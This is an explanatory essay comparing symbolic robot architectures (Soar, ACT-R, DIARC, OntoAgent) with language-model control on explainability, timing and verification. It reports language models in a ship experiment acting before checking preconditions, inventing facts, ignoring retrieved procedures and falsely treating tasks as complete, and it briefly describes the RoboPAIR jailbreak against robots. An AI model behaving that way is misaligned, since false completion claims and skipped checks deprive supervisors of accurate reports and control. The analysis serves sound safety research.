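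### Passing the uncertainty upward

A robot could keep the score of 0.62 instead of replacing it with a plain fact. DIARC does this for some of its reasoning, such as rules about where to grasp a knife. Each observation and rule has a confidence interval. An interval from 1 to 1 means the statement is certainly true, and one from 0 to 1 means the robot has no evidence either way. A supervisor can learn more from an interval than from a single score. An interval from 0.60 to 0.64 would suggest plenty of mixed evidence, while one from 0.2 to 0.95 would suggest the robot had gathered little evidence.

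The robot can then choose its threshold to suit the action, and Scheutz and colleagues allow DIARC's confidence threshold to depend on context. Suppose a collision is ten times as bad as an unnecessary stop. If p is the probability that the path is clear, driving has an expected loss of 10(1 − p) and stopping has an expected loss of p. Driving is better only if p is above 10/11, or about 0.91, so at 0.62 the robot should stop. Scores also show how uncertainty accumulates in a plan. If a plan depends on five independent facts, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all five are true is 59%, but a trace without scores would list all five as true.

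The robot must still decide whether to act, however, so a threshold remains. Scores also help only if they are accurate. If a detector mistakenly gives the blocked corridor 0.97, the mistake reaches the higher levels of the system with a high score that makes it look reliable. The study of the robotic mule suggested that people do not necessarily benefit from seeing the uncertainty, although its participants were following the robot's plans and not checking individual sensor readings.

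### Recording and explaining perception separately

Another option is to give the perceptual component its own explanation. Mota and Sridharan mention heat maps, which mark the parts of an input that most influenced a neural network. In the corridor, a heat map might show that the detector had responded to the floor visible through the crate. That would help the person who retrains the detector, just as explainers for other robot modules help their developers. The supervisor could not learn from it whether the path was clear, and she could judge that faster from the image itself.

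Either method depends on the robot having kept the image and linked it to the fact. Peller-Konrad, Kartmann and colleagues (2022), in *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture and its Implementation*, argue that a robot's memory should do this. They designed a system for the ARMAR humanoid robots that stores plans and relations together with images, joint positions and forces, organises them by time and lets other components inspect them. They list explanation among the abilities such a memory should support. They evaluated transfer speed, compression, and how well the system reproduces and predicts data, but not whether the records help people find perceptual errors.

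Soar needs extra work to keep a comparable record, because its episodic memory stores symbols but not the geometry in the Spatial Visual System. When Mininger and Laird's agent leaves a room, it copies each object's position, rotation and size into working memory so that the next snapshot includes them. An investigator can then see where the robot believed the objects were, but not what the camera recorded.

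### Letting the robot ask

A person who can see the scene may be able to correct a symbol in seconds. When Mininger and Laird's robot drops a block and cannot find it, it asks for help. Someone puts the block back on the table and says "Here is the cube", and the robot reconnects the old symbol to the block.

A DIARC robot can also ask what a word means. In a demonstration by Scheutz and colleagues, a person tells the robot to pick up a knife by the handle, and the robot asks what a handle is. The person answers that it is the orange part of the knife, and the robot can then grasp the knife there. But the robot has learned only this description, so if it applied it to a knife with an orange blade, it could report that it was holding the handle when it was gripping the blade.

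A robot's clarifying questions can mislead people. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) points out that DIARC used to ask which object a person meant before checking whether it would obey the order. When the order is to steal a cash box, asking "Do you mean the green cash box or the red one?" suggests that the robot is willing to steal one. In the revised version, the robot first simulates each interpretation. If several are permissible and feasible, it asks only about those. If only one is, it states its assumption and acts. If none is, it explains why it refuses each.

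Jackson and Williams showed 80 people a video in which someone tells a robot to steal a cash box. One group saw the robot ask which box, and the other saw it refuse to steal either. Viewers of the refusal were less likely to think the robot considered the theft permissible, and they found its reply more appropriate. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit the predicted difference than no difference, were about 12,900 and 7,700 respectively. Viewers of the refusal also considered the theft itself less permissible, with a much smaller factor of 18.7. The experiment is good evidence that a badly timed question gives a false impression of a robot's rules, but it did not test whether questions correct mistakes in perception.

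For that purpose, the main limitation is that a robot can offer a choice only among objects it has symbols for. In another of Jackson and Williams's examples, someone asks for "the vase". The robot knows of two vases and may not touch the fragile one, so it assumes the person means the plastic one and fetches it. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person might have meant a third vase that the robot cannot see. Because the robot announces its assumption, the person at least has a chance to object. They suggest requiring confirmation where a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

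The robot in the corridor would not have asked anything, because its score was above the threshold and left no ambiguity to resolve. Its developers could add a second threshold and have it ask whenever the score falls between 0.6 and 0.9. If it checked the path once a minute and a fifth of its readings fell in that range, its supervisor would have to answer 12 questions an hour. The robot would still not ask about a mistaken reading that scored 0.97.

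## Deciding in time

A robot driving towards a crate has to stop before it gets there, so even the right decision is useless if it comes too late. A system operates in real time if it meets deadlines like this one, whatever its average speed. A controller that always responds within 50 milliseconds will meet a 100-millisecond deadline, while one that usually takes 1 millisecond but occasionally takes 300 will sometimes miss it.

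*Systematic Integration of Cognitive and Robotic Architectures* (Scheutz, Harris and Schermerhorn, 2013) describes how a robot with a cognitive architecture can miss such a deadline. The robot detects an obstacle and begins to reason about the best way around it, but nothing stops the motors, so it crashes while still reasoning.

### Three clocks

Whether a supervised robot stops in time depends on three processes that run at very different speeds. Motor control adjusts the wheels or joints many times a second. Deliberation selects the next action. The supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it and press a button. The table shows how far a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels during each. The figures for motor control and the supervisor are assumptions, because these times vary between robots and between people.

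| What happens | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| One motor-control update, at 100 a second | 10 milliseconds | 1 centimetre |
| One average Soar cycle | Under 1 millisecond | Under 1 millimetre |
| One ACT-R cycle, in modelled human time | 50 milliseconds | 5 centimetres |
| The supervisor reacts and presses stop | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 metres |
| The supervisor reads a 12-word explanation, at four words a second | 3 seconds | 3 metres |

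Braking adds to these distances. If the robot slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs another half metre to stop, so it ends up 2 metres past the point where the supervisor could first have seen the problem. Even if her command had to pass through the robot's deliberation, cutting that step from 50 milliseconds to 1 would shorten the total distance by only about 5 centimetres.

Deliberation time matters much more when the robot has to stop by itself. If someone steps out of a doorway 60 centimetres ahead and braking takes 50 centimetres, the robot has only the remaining 10 centimetres, or 100 milliseconds, to detect the person and decide to stop.

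### Modelled time and computing time

The 50 milliseconds in ACT-R are an estimate of how long a person takes, and the program adds them up on a simulated clock. The computer itself may take more or less time. According to Scheutz and colleagues, how long the standard version of ACT-R takes depends on how much knowledge it holds.

Simulated time and real computing time can even move in opposite directions. In *Long-Term Symbolic Learning*, Kennedy and Trafton (2007) gave ACT-R a long series of problems that involved rearranging three blocks. On the simulated clock, the model solved them faster with practice, as people do. But the real computing time per problem rose until the program froze, which happened after 340 problems on an old computer with little memory. Robot builders who looked only at the simulated clock would have thought their program was speeding up.

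Soar's published cycle times measure computing time. *Cognitive Robotics Using the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, Kinkade and colleagues, 2012) puts the limit for a responsive agent at 50 to 100 milliseconds per cycle. It reports that Soar's cycle stays below 50 milliseconds and averages less than 1 millisecond on ordinary computers.

A decision can be slow even when each cycle is short, because it may take many cycles. One Soar robot plans a route using rules that search the map step by step. A search of 200 cycles would take 0.2 seconds at 1 millisecond per cycle, but 10 seconds at 50 milliseconds. Soar can still react during the search because it takes in new sensor data on every cycle. In an example from Laird, an agent is working out which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one. Soar drops the unfinished reasoning and selects the remaining block.

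An agent can also track how long it has spent in a substate and settle for an inferior or even random choice if time is short. A faithful explanation of that choice has to mention the time limit, since the agent's knowledge about the options would not account for the choice.

DIARC has no common cycle. Each action script runs in its own thread and priorities settle conflicts between them, so a script that watches for obstacles does not have to wait for one that is parsing a sentence. But running in parallel does not alone guarantee that any component meets its deadline. Messages from different sensors may also arrive at different times, so the robot may combine a new laser reading with an older camera image. An investigator then has to match several logs by their time stamps, whereas in Soar she can look up what working memory contained on a particular cycle.

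### Is a serial cycle too slow for a robot?

Oruganti and colleagues, who developed OntoAgent, claim that Soar's serial decision cycle can make it less responsive when time is critical, and that ACT-R/E's human timescale limits its use in high-frequency control. They contrast both architectures with DIARC's parallel layers.

The measurements do not support the first claim as a general objection to Soar. Soar is serial only in that it selects one operator at a time. In the doorway example, Soar would have time for about 100 average cycles before the robot had to brake. Soar's weakness is that some cycles take far longer than average, particularly after the agent has accumulated a lot of knowledge.

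The claim about ACT-R is stronger. A robot that keeps to the modelled 50 milliseconds per rule can fire at most 20 rules a second, and only two in the doorway example. Twenty rules a second is fast enough to choose a corridor but too slow to control the force of a grip. The robot's builders could let the rules fire faster, but its timing would no longer match a person's, and that match is one of the main reasons to use ACT-R.

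Neither architecture has to control the motors directly, though. Soar passes its commands to continuous controllers. HARMONIC, the system in which Oruganti and colleagues run OntoAgent, likewise leaves movement and safety reactions to a separate layer that keeps running however long the reasoning takes. They acknowledge that a stop command from the reasoning layer can arrive after the robot has passed its target, so OntoAgent delegates the stopping. Slow reasoning is therefore a problem for their architecture too. Comparing the worst-case response times of all four architectures on the same robot would be more informative.

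### Why learning can slow a robot down

Learning can make a robot that runs on Soar slower. Soar's learned rules replace long stretches of reasoning, but the program has to check each rule against working memory, and checking a single rule can take longer than the reasoning that the rule replaces.

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured this in eight tasks ("chunk" is Soar's name for a learned rule). Learning reduced the number of actions in every task by a factor of between 5 and 14. In four tasks, total matching time fell to between a fifth and a tenth of what it had been. In the other four it did not fall appreciably, and in some of those it rose sharply. In the worst case, a magic-square puzzle, the agent needed about a seventh as many actions, but matching took 25 times as long per action and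 four times as long overall. Among several dozen tasks that people had programmed in Soar, only these four had the problem, but a robot's builders cannot easily predict when a new rule will cause it.

The reason is clearest when an agent moves across a grid in which each point connects to four neighbours. After travelling from A to B in four steps, the agent learns a rule that applies whenever a four-step path leads to the destination. To check the rule, Soar looks for every such path. It finds 4 paths of one step, 16 of two, 64 of three and 256 of four, for a total of 340 partial matches. Before learning, the agent needed only 4 at each step. A rule for eight-step paths would produce 87,380 partial matches.

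Tambe and colleagues solved this by restricting how programmers may describe a situation. Each attribute may have only one value, so the attribute "connected", which held all four of a point's neighbours, is replaced by four attributes, one each for the neighbour above, below, left and right. The agent then learns a rule for one particular route, such as up, right, up, right, and Soar can check it with 4 partial matches. It takes 25 such rules to cover every destination that the general rule covered, but Soar can check them all with only 100 partial matches.

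The next table gives total run times, including work other than matching, for three of the problem tasks. Where the restricted rules were less general, Tambe and colleagues trained the agent until it had covered the same situations.

| Task | Several values allowed: seconds before and after learning | Rules learned | One value allowed: seconds before and after learning | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
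| Eight-puzzle | 28.7 → 34.6 | 11 | 26.7 → 8.9 | 86 |
| Grid | 23.4 → 12.7 | 17 | 19.8 → 3.1 | 142 |
| Magic square | 13.9 → 18.7 | 5 | 12.6 → 2.7 | 5 |

The restriction makes a robot's response time easier to predict, but a person reviewing what the robot has learned may have eight times as many rules to read. This was the case for Soar's arithmetic agent with its older, more specific rules.

Stopping the check after a fixed time would be a poor fix. Tambe and colleagues point out that the interrupted rule might be the one that controls an important device in an emergency. The trace would also be misleading, because a rule that Soar had not finished checking would look the same as one that did not apply.

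Another remedy is for the robot to forget rules it has not used for a long time. Kennedy and Trafton cite earlier work in which Soar ran faster after deleting such rules. The robot's builders should keep a copy of the deleted rules elsewhere, since one of them may explain an earlier accident.

ACT-R slowed down for other reasons. A fault in the program made it keep the names of temporary memory items indefinitely, and the full activation formula needs the time of every past use of a memory. An approximation of the formula keeps the exact times of only the most recent uses and assumes that earlier ones were evenly spread. With the fault fixed and this approximation in place, ACT-R solved 1,000 block problems without freezing. However, an investigator can no longer recalculate exactly why ACT-R retrieved an old memory instead of another, unless a separate log has kept the times.

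### The growing cost of remembering

A robot's record of its own past can also slow it down. Laird and colleagues ran a simulated robot for an hour while it explored a building and occasionally searched its episodic memory. When it kept its map in working memory, its slowest cycles took much longer, because Soar had more to reconstruct in each remembered episode. Moving the map to long-term memory and clearing out little-used items kept the cycles short. But if the robot cleared them out too quickly, it could not keep enough information to plan.

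Derbinsky, Li and Laird tested longer runs in *Algorithms for Scaling in a General Episodic Memory*, using a robot that explored 100 offices and then patrolled them. They timed Soar's answers to questions such as when the robot had last been heading for doorway 5. With the existing search method, the longest searches passed 50 milliseconds in less than 12 hours. Search times grew more slowly with an improved method, and the researchers projected that searches would stay under 50 milliseconds for about 694 million episodes, or just over three days. A robot that works for a week without a restart would need another change, such as storing less in each episode.

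A robot might use these same searches to answer a supervisor's question about its past. It should therefore run them while standing still, or on a copy of its memory, so that explaining an earlier decision does not delay the next one.

### Putting slow reasoning inside a fast robot

Scheutz and colleagues compared two ways to connect a cognitive architecture to a robot. In the first, the cognitive architecture controls the sensors and motors, and every action has to start in its cycle. This is simple to program and works for picking up an object, but the robot may react too late to catch the object if it slips. The cognitive architecture may also base its decision on something the sensors no longer detect.

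In the second approach, which they preferred for robots, the cognitive architecture is one component among many. They embedded ACT-R in DIARC this way, and did the same separately with ICARUS, a cognitive architecture that organises skills in hierarchies. DIARC turned laser readings into symbols, such as a doorway 2 metres straight ahead, and passed the reasoning component the ones it had requested. It could also interrupt the reasoning component with urgent ones, such as a hazard. The reasoning component sent action requests to DIARC, which reported whether each action was still running, had succeeded or had failed. ACT-R needed new buffers for this because its standard ones model a person's eyes and hands.

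DIARC treated the requests only as intentions. A fast process with higher priority, such as obstacle avoidance, could override them at a level Scheutz and colleagues call "subconscious" to the reasoning component.

Scheutz and colleagues tested both combinations in an office on a Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled robot with a laser range finder. The robot drove around tables, chairs and people without colliding or getting stuck. But they had switched off DIARC's obstacle avoidance to give the reasoning component full control. The runs therefore show that ACT-R and ICARUS could each steer this robot, but they don't test how well slow reasoning and fast reflexes work together. Scheutz and colleagues give no speeds or response times, so the runs are also little help in predicting how either architecture would cope with the person in the doorway.

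Switching off the reflexes made the robot's behaviour easier to explain. When ICARUS detected an obstacle ahead and free space to the left, for example, a readable skill made the robot stop and turn left. With the reflexes on, the robot would have a second safeguard, but some of its turns would not come from a rule.

### Which acts can a robot explain beforehand?

A robot can explain an act in advance if the act can wait. Before it enters a room, picks up a mug or lets go of a knife, it can pause, give its reason and ask for approval. The pause only makes the task take longer, and the differences between the architectures' cycle times hardly matter.

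A supervisor can stop a moving robot's next action only if the robot announces it early enough. If a robot moving at 1 metre per second announces that it will turn into a doorway and gives its reason in 12 words, it travels 3 metres while the supervisor reads, 1.5 metres while she reacts and half a metre while it brakes. It must therefore announce the turn 5 metres before the doorway. If it first detects the doorway at 2 metres, she cannot stop the turn in time, however quickly the robot reasons. Slowing to 0.4 metres per second would reduce the distance needed to about 1.9 metres. A shorter message, such as an arrow on a display, would also help, with the reason available afterwards.

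A supervisor cannot approve an emergency stop while it happens, so she can only approve the policy in advance, for instance that the robot will brake for anything closer than 60 centimetres. This works for a reflex with a fixed threshold, because she can read and test the threshold.

The decision trace may not show why the reflex stopped the robot. If the laser reading went straight to the brakes, working memory never contained a fact about an obstacle. The reasoning component might have a record only of a request to move forward and its failure. In Scheutz and colleagues' design, a failure report can include the type of failure, such as an override by another process, but somebody has to program the fast process to supply it. Without that information, a program that explains the robot's actions from its goals might report that the robot stopped because it had arrived.

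The fast process can brake first and then write a short record with the sensor, the reading, the threshold and the time. Where the deadline allows, developers can also put the stopping condition in a Soar rule, so the trace contains the reason from the start. At Soar's average speed, the robot would travel about a millimetre further before braking, but if a cycle took 200 milliseconds, it would travel 20 centimetres further, so a separate reflex should remain as a backup.

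## The case for symbolic reasoning over flexible learned models

A robot that reasons with explicit rules can usually do only what somebody has encoded. The argument for accepting that limit has four premises:

1. A supervisor needs the true reasons for a robot's decisions.
2. The decision trace of a symbolic reasoner supplies them.
3. Language models and vision-language-action models do not supply them reliably.
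4. Where errors are dangerous, true reasons are worth the loss of flexibility.

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. A language model produces text, so on a robot it usually either names an action for other software to carry out or writes code to carry out the action.

In *HARMONIC*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2025) accept the burden of encoding domain knowledge so that people can understand what their robots intend and why. Sridharan, in *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, shares many of their worries but would still use neural networks as one tool among several. He points out that even when researchers can attribute a decision to particular parts of a network, they often cannot say what those parts mean.

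### Reasons and track records

A supervisor can rely on a robot without understanding it. If she knows that it picks the right part 96% of the time, she can have someone check the containers without ever hearing the robot's reasons. Most people trust lifts on the same basis. If a good enough record can replace an explanation, the first premise is false.

A supervisor can learn from a robot's track record how often it fails, but she may need to know whether it is about to fail now. At 96% accuracy, a batch of 500 parts will contain about 20 mistakes, and the percentage doesn't help her find them. It also holds only for conditions similar to those in which it was measured, so new lighting or a new supplier's bracket could invalidate it before anyone noticed. The robot's reasons for a decision help her judge the individual case, particularly when she knows something the robot does not.

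The premise that supervisors need a robot's true reasons is too broad. They need them mainly to find the cause of a failure and to catch plans based on outdated information. Quick approvals and emergency stops seldom depend on reasons, and a robot that sorts brackets behind a fence hardly needs to justify each grasp.

### Proving that a rule always holds

One objection to the second premise is that symbolic traces have gaps. ACT-R chooses between rules using utilities that the rules have no access to, Soar's learned rules leave out the steps that produced them, and no trace of rules and facts can show that a detector was wrong. HARMONIC's motor layer can also call learned policies and vision-language-action models. The 2025 claim by Oruganti and colleagues that people could trace every HARMONIC decision, down to "individual motor commands", therefore cannot hold for every robot built this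 way.

Engineers know where most of these gaps are and can close some of them by recording more. Another advantage of explicit rules is that developers can try to prove things about them in advance, without relying on anyone to read a trace. One common method uses a program called a model checker, which explores every state that a system can reach. It either confirms that a property always holds or returns a sequence of steps that violates it. For a robot that clears tables, the property might be that it never picks up someone's mug without permission. A proof would cover every combination of mugs, owners and requests that the model can represent, while a trace can only show that the robot followed the rule during a particular run.

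In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) prepared three small agents for such proofs, each in a Soar and an ACT-R version. One eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty, another recalls which person was in which place, and the third measures out water using jugs of 3 and 5 litres. The researchers translated the agents by hand into state machines for the model checker nuXmv, which could test whether each agent completes its task and always halts, but they did not run the checker. They found the translation tedious and error-prone, even though the two jugs can hold only 24 combinations of whole litres. A robot that keeps track of 40 independent yes-or-no facts has about a trillion possible states. Model checkers can handle many states at once, but at that size somebody would have to automate the translation.

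The translation also left out ACT-R's random memory retrieval, its utility learning and Soar's rule learning, so a proof could be misleading. In the ACT-R version of the first agent, eating takes priority because its rule has a higher utility. With noise on, an agent that is both hungry and thirsty will sometimes drink first. A proof that it always eats first could therefore hold for the state machine but not for the running program. Soar has a similar problem if it learns a new rule after the check, because the proof no longer covers the running agent.

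Other projects have automated more of the work. Ganeriwala and colleagues report that Langenfeld and colleagues translated ACT-R models into state machines with clocks and could automatically find deadlocks and incorrectly implemented rules. Some members of Ganeriwala's group had earlier translated Soar agents, including their reinforcement learning, into nuXmv automatically to check safety properties.

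These proofs assume the robot's facts are correct, so the robot that drove into the transparent crate would have passed verification. Formal verification is still an advantage of explicit rules. A language model has no list of conditions that a developer could check in the same way, so its developers rely much more on testing samples of its behaviour.

### Six language models in a ship's engine room

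The third premise concerns what learned models do in practice. In 2026, Oruganti and colleagues tested it by replacing OntoAgent, the symbolic reasoner in HARMONIC, with language models while keeping the rest of the robot's software the same.

A mechanic on a ship, called Daniel, tells the robot that an engine is overheating. The robot should suggest causes, look up the service records and, once Daniel decides to replace the thermostat, fetch a new one from the stores. Before it sets off, it needs to find out what the right thermostat looks like and where it is kept.

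The six models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each completed five trials using only its own knowledge, then five more with a tool for retrieving written procedures, for a total of 60 trials. The procedures described the contents of OntoAgent's scripts in plain English. One stated explicitly that the robot must know the object's features and location before taking any physical action.

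| Measure | OntoAgent (reference) | Models alone | Models with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking features and location | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the object | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Suggested causes before consulting the service log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Invented facts per trial | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose the correct action, "search" | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

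Most of the failed fetches happened because the language model chose the "waypoint" command instead of "search". With "search", the robot looks for the object as it drives, and its fast motor layer stops it as soon as the object appears. With "waypoint", the robot drives to a stored location without looking, so the language model has to detect the object, in this case a thermostat, in the incoming perception data and send a separate command to stop. New data arrived twice a second, and each update required another response from the model. By the time the stop command arrived, the robot had passed the thermostat.

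The models chose "waypoint" in 15 trials, although the tool descriptions explained the difference in both conditions. The robot did not recover in any of these trials. In seven it repeated a behaviour in a loop, in four the model treated the task as complete without finding the thermostat, in three the robot stalled, and in one it lost track of where it was. Without the procedures, this choice accounts for 13 of the 16 incomplete trials.

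Acting too early was harder to notice. With procedures, the models acted before checking in 60% of trials but completed the task in 83%, so they did both in at least 43%. A supervisor who judged by results would have approved those trials. She would have discovered the missing check only when the stores held two thermostats and the robot brought the wrong one.

### How far the experiment supports the premise

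OntoAgent's developers designed the scenario, encoded the possible causes of overheating and wrote the script that gives priority to "search". They then used OntoAgent's reasoning on this task as the definition of correct behaviour. Because the program is deterministic, it will score 100% against that definition, so its column in the table is not a test result in the same sense as the others.

This matters most for the diagnosis. The researchers wanted the robot to suggest causes from general knowledge before it opened the service log, as OntoAgent does. But a mechanic could reasonably read the log first, and in this scenario the log revealed the thermostat's age. The rise from 7% to 70% shows that the procedures changed the models' behavior, but it is less clear that their diagnoses improved.

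The effective sample is also smaller than the 30 trials in each condition. Oruganti and colleagues ran six models five times each, with settings that minimized variation between runs, so the five trials of one model may be nearly identical. Their statistical tests treat all 30 trials as independent. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is closer to six, and results varied widely among those six models. Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, improved most with the procedures. Gemini 3 Pro did not improve, even though it read them.

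GPT-5 Mini never retrieved either procedure, yet it went from no causal hypotheses based on its own knowledge to an average of seven per trial. The researchers credit the system prompt, but both conditions used the same base prompt. Some other difference between the conditions, perhaps just the presence of the retrieval tool, may have affected the models. If so, the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge as cleanly as intended.

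The robot identified objects by printed markers, so the task did not test whether OntoAgent could recognise a thermostat by its appearance, the step at which symbolic systems are often weakest. All six models have also since been superseded.

Oruganti and colleagues conclude that the failures are "architectural rather than knowledge-based", which fits the premature actions better than the choice of command. Their data suggest that the choice of command did depend on knowledge, because written knowledge raised the models from 57% to 93%. OntoAgent chose correctly because someone had already worked out the answer and put it in a script. OntoAgent also always checks a plan's requirements before acting, whereas a language model can read a requirement and fail to follow it. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the fetching procedure in 80% of its trials and followed it in none. But this only shows that something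 has to enforce the check. A short program that blocked any fetch command with missing details might do that without replacing the language model.

The researchers also warn that a robot that checks its preconditions in 60% of trials "is not 60% safe; it is unpredictably unsafe". By their own figures, the models checked in only 40% of trials, which makes the warning stronger. A supervisor who cannot tell which trials those were has to treat every action as unchecked.

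### When a model's words and actions differ

A language model can explain its choices in fluent English, but the ship experiment gives some reason to doubt that this meets a supervisor's needs. With the procedures available, the models expressed uncertainty about their diagnosis in 93% of trials, up from 43%, and they invented no fewer facts. A supervisor would naturally take a phrase like "it might be the thermostat" as a sign of care, but in this experiment such wording did not indicate greater accuracy.

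The logs could also mislead her. If she saw that Opus 4.6 had retrieved the procedure for fetching an object, she would probably assume that the model had followed it. In the four trials where a model wrongly treated the task as complete, she would have had to check for the thermostat herself.

These are mismatches between a model's words and its behaviour, or between its words and the world, so they do not directly test faithfulness. Oruganti and colleagues also planned to record whether each model reasoned about the consequences of a command before choosing it, which would have been a more direct test, but they report no figures for this.

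The removal test could show whether a model's stated reason was decisive in a particular decision. Suppose a model chooses "search" and gives as its reason that the robot will then stop automatically. An investigator could delete the sentence about automatic stopping from the tool's description and rerun the model many times. If it still chooses "search" just as often, the stated reason was probably not decisive.

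This would be easier in one respect than with a symbolic robot, because the prompt in the ship experiment contained everything the model received about the situation: the instructions, the conversation, earlier actions and their outcomes, remembered objects and the latest perception data. A developer who saved each prompt could replay any decision with one fact removed, much as Debrief did for the simulated fighter pilot. That would identify which inputs mattered, but not how the model used them to reach its choice. Replaying decisions would also become impossible if the company that runs the model withdrew it.

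A vision-language-action model gives the investigator less evidence about why the robot acted, since its output is movement. If a gripper closes too early, any explanation in words has to come from another program, and that explanation may be a guess.

Developers have started to test related abilities. Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the benchmark tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and flags impossible tasks. Both are among the purposes of DIARC's checks. But a robot can refuse correctly and still give the wrong reason, as the wheeled robot did when it said it couldn't squat because it hadn't been taught how.

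### What flexible models can do now

The strongest objection to symbolic reasoning is that it gives up the flexibility of learned models, which is now considerable. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and playing a checkmate on a chessboard. For each task, a model gets five practice episodes and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

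GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

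A developer could write rules for any one of these tasks, but it would be much harder to write rules for all ten that work in rooms the developer had never seen. Still, 39 failures in 100 would be far too many for a robot working beside people. The benchmark also scores only what the robot achieves, so it doesn't measure whether anyone can find out why it failed. The models' notes and code might help explain failures, since people can read them.

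Vision-language-action models do better on narrow tasks in real factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest one. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, though DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the trial's length. One model tracked the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The workflow model might be able to report which bracket came next, but a dropped bracket could result from an error in Gemini Robotics 2.5, which produces movements.

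General models can beat specialised ones at tasks that require understanding an instruction. On RoboColiseum, a simulation benchmark, four leading language models outscored specialised robot policies at following instructions and spatial understanding. But all four did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

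A robot may perform worse when its control method is easier to read. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When Astra controlled the movements itself using camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it instead selected ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier task. The second method produces a list of named movements, which is close to what a supervisor would want in a trace. The result comes from one robot and one company's tests, and the conventional software was not a cognitive architecture, but it suggests that making control more readable can reduce performance even when the model is the same.

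*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay in favour of letting language models operate robots, acknowledges that the models respond slowly and may be less reliable than established systems in safety-critical uses. Its author expects both problems to be solvable.

### What it costs to write knowledge down

Before a symbolic robot can handle a new kind of task, someone usually has to describe the objects, causes, conditions and steps involved. Oruganti and colleagues don't say how many hours this took on the ship, but they report that writing the plain-English procedures for the language models required effort and expertise comparable to encoding the knowledge for OntoAgent. If that is typical, a language model that needs detailed procedures saves its developers little work.

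A learned model often needs much less specification than a symbolic system. In one RoboColiseum task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. After the testers added a hint to hold it by the handles, the robot lifted it steadily with both hands. An encoded rule would need symbols for the pot and its handles and a way to detect them. But the rule would apply whenever its conditions matched, whereas the ship experiment showed that a model may read an instruction and act against it.

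Learned skills require labour too. The interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that a person remotely operates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings. At two minutes each, 300 demonstrations would take ten hours, before any training. If the task changes slightly, someone may have to record more. A developer can change a symbolic rule in minutes and see which decisions it affects. The 2025 HARMONIC paper lists such piecemeal updating among the main advantages of symbolic robots.

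Explicit knowledge can also reduce the data a robot needs. Sridharan describes agents that have to cooperate with teammates they have never worked with. The agents combined logical rules with small decision trees that predicted what the others would do. With 5,000 training examples, they outperformed leading learned systems that used several hundred thousand. So a symbolic system can adapt to some situations that nobody encoded, if it has a suitable way to learn about them.

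### Outside the encoded domain

Every robot eventually meets something its developers did not expect, and a flexible model can help it cope well. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, used GPT Astra to guide a humanoid robot through a kitchen it had neither seen before nor been trained for. When someone said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it, the medicine was out of view, so the robot used stored images to work out where it had seen it. A DIARC robot without a definition of medicine would have had to ask what the word meant. However, these demonstrations give little evidence of how often the system fails.

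Supporters of symbolic reasoning reply that it is safer for the robot to ask. Sridharan thinks learned models predict extremely well on well-defined tasks but may make arbitrary decisions in truly novel situations. A robot that stops when a condition is missing gives its supervisor a chance to step in.

This reply works only if the robot can detect that something is missing. No rule stopped the DIARC robot from raising its arms while it held a knife, so it had nothing to ask about. Outside its encoded domain, a symbolic robot acts cautiously only when its rules can detect a gap. The supervisor could read the rules and add the missing one, which is a real advantage, but only after the event.

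Disguised orders are another kind of unexpected situation. The 2025 HARMONIC paper cites an attack called RoboPAIR, which tricks robots controlled by language models into dangerous behaviour. Resistance has since improved. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of several hundred harmful prompts disguised as normal requests, up from 82% for an earlier Google model for robots, 凤凰网 reports. At that rate, one such request in 200 would still get through. A disguised request cannot change an explicit rule that only certain people may order the robot to hand over a knife, although someone could still deceive the robot about who is speaking.

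### When is the lost flexibility worth it?

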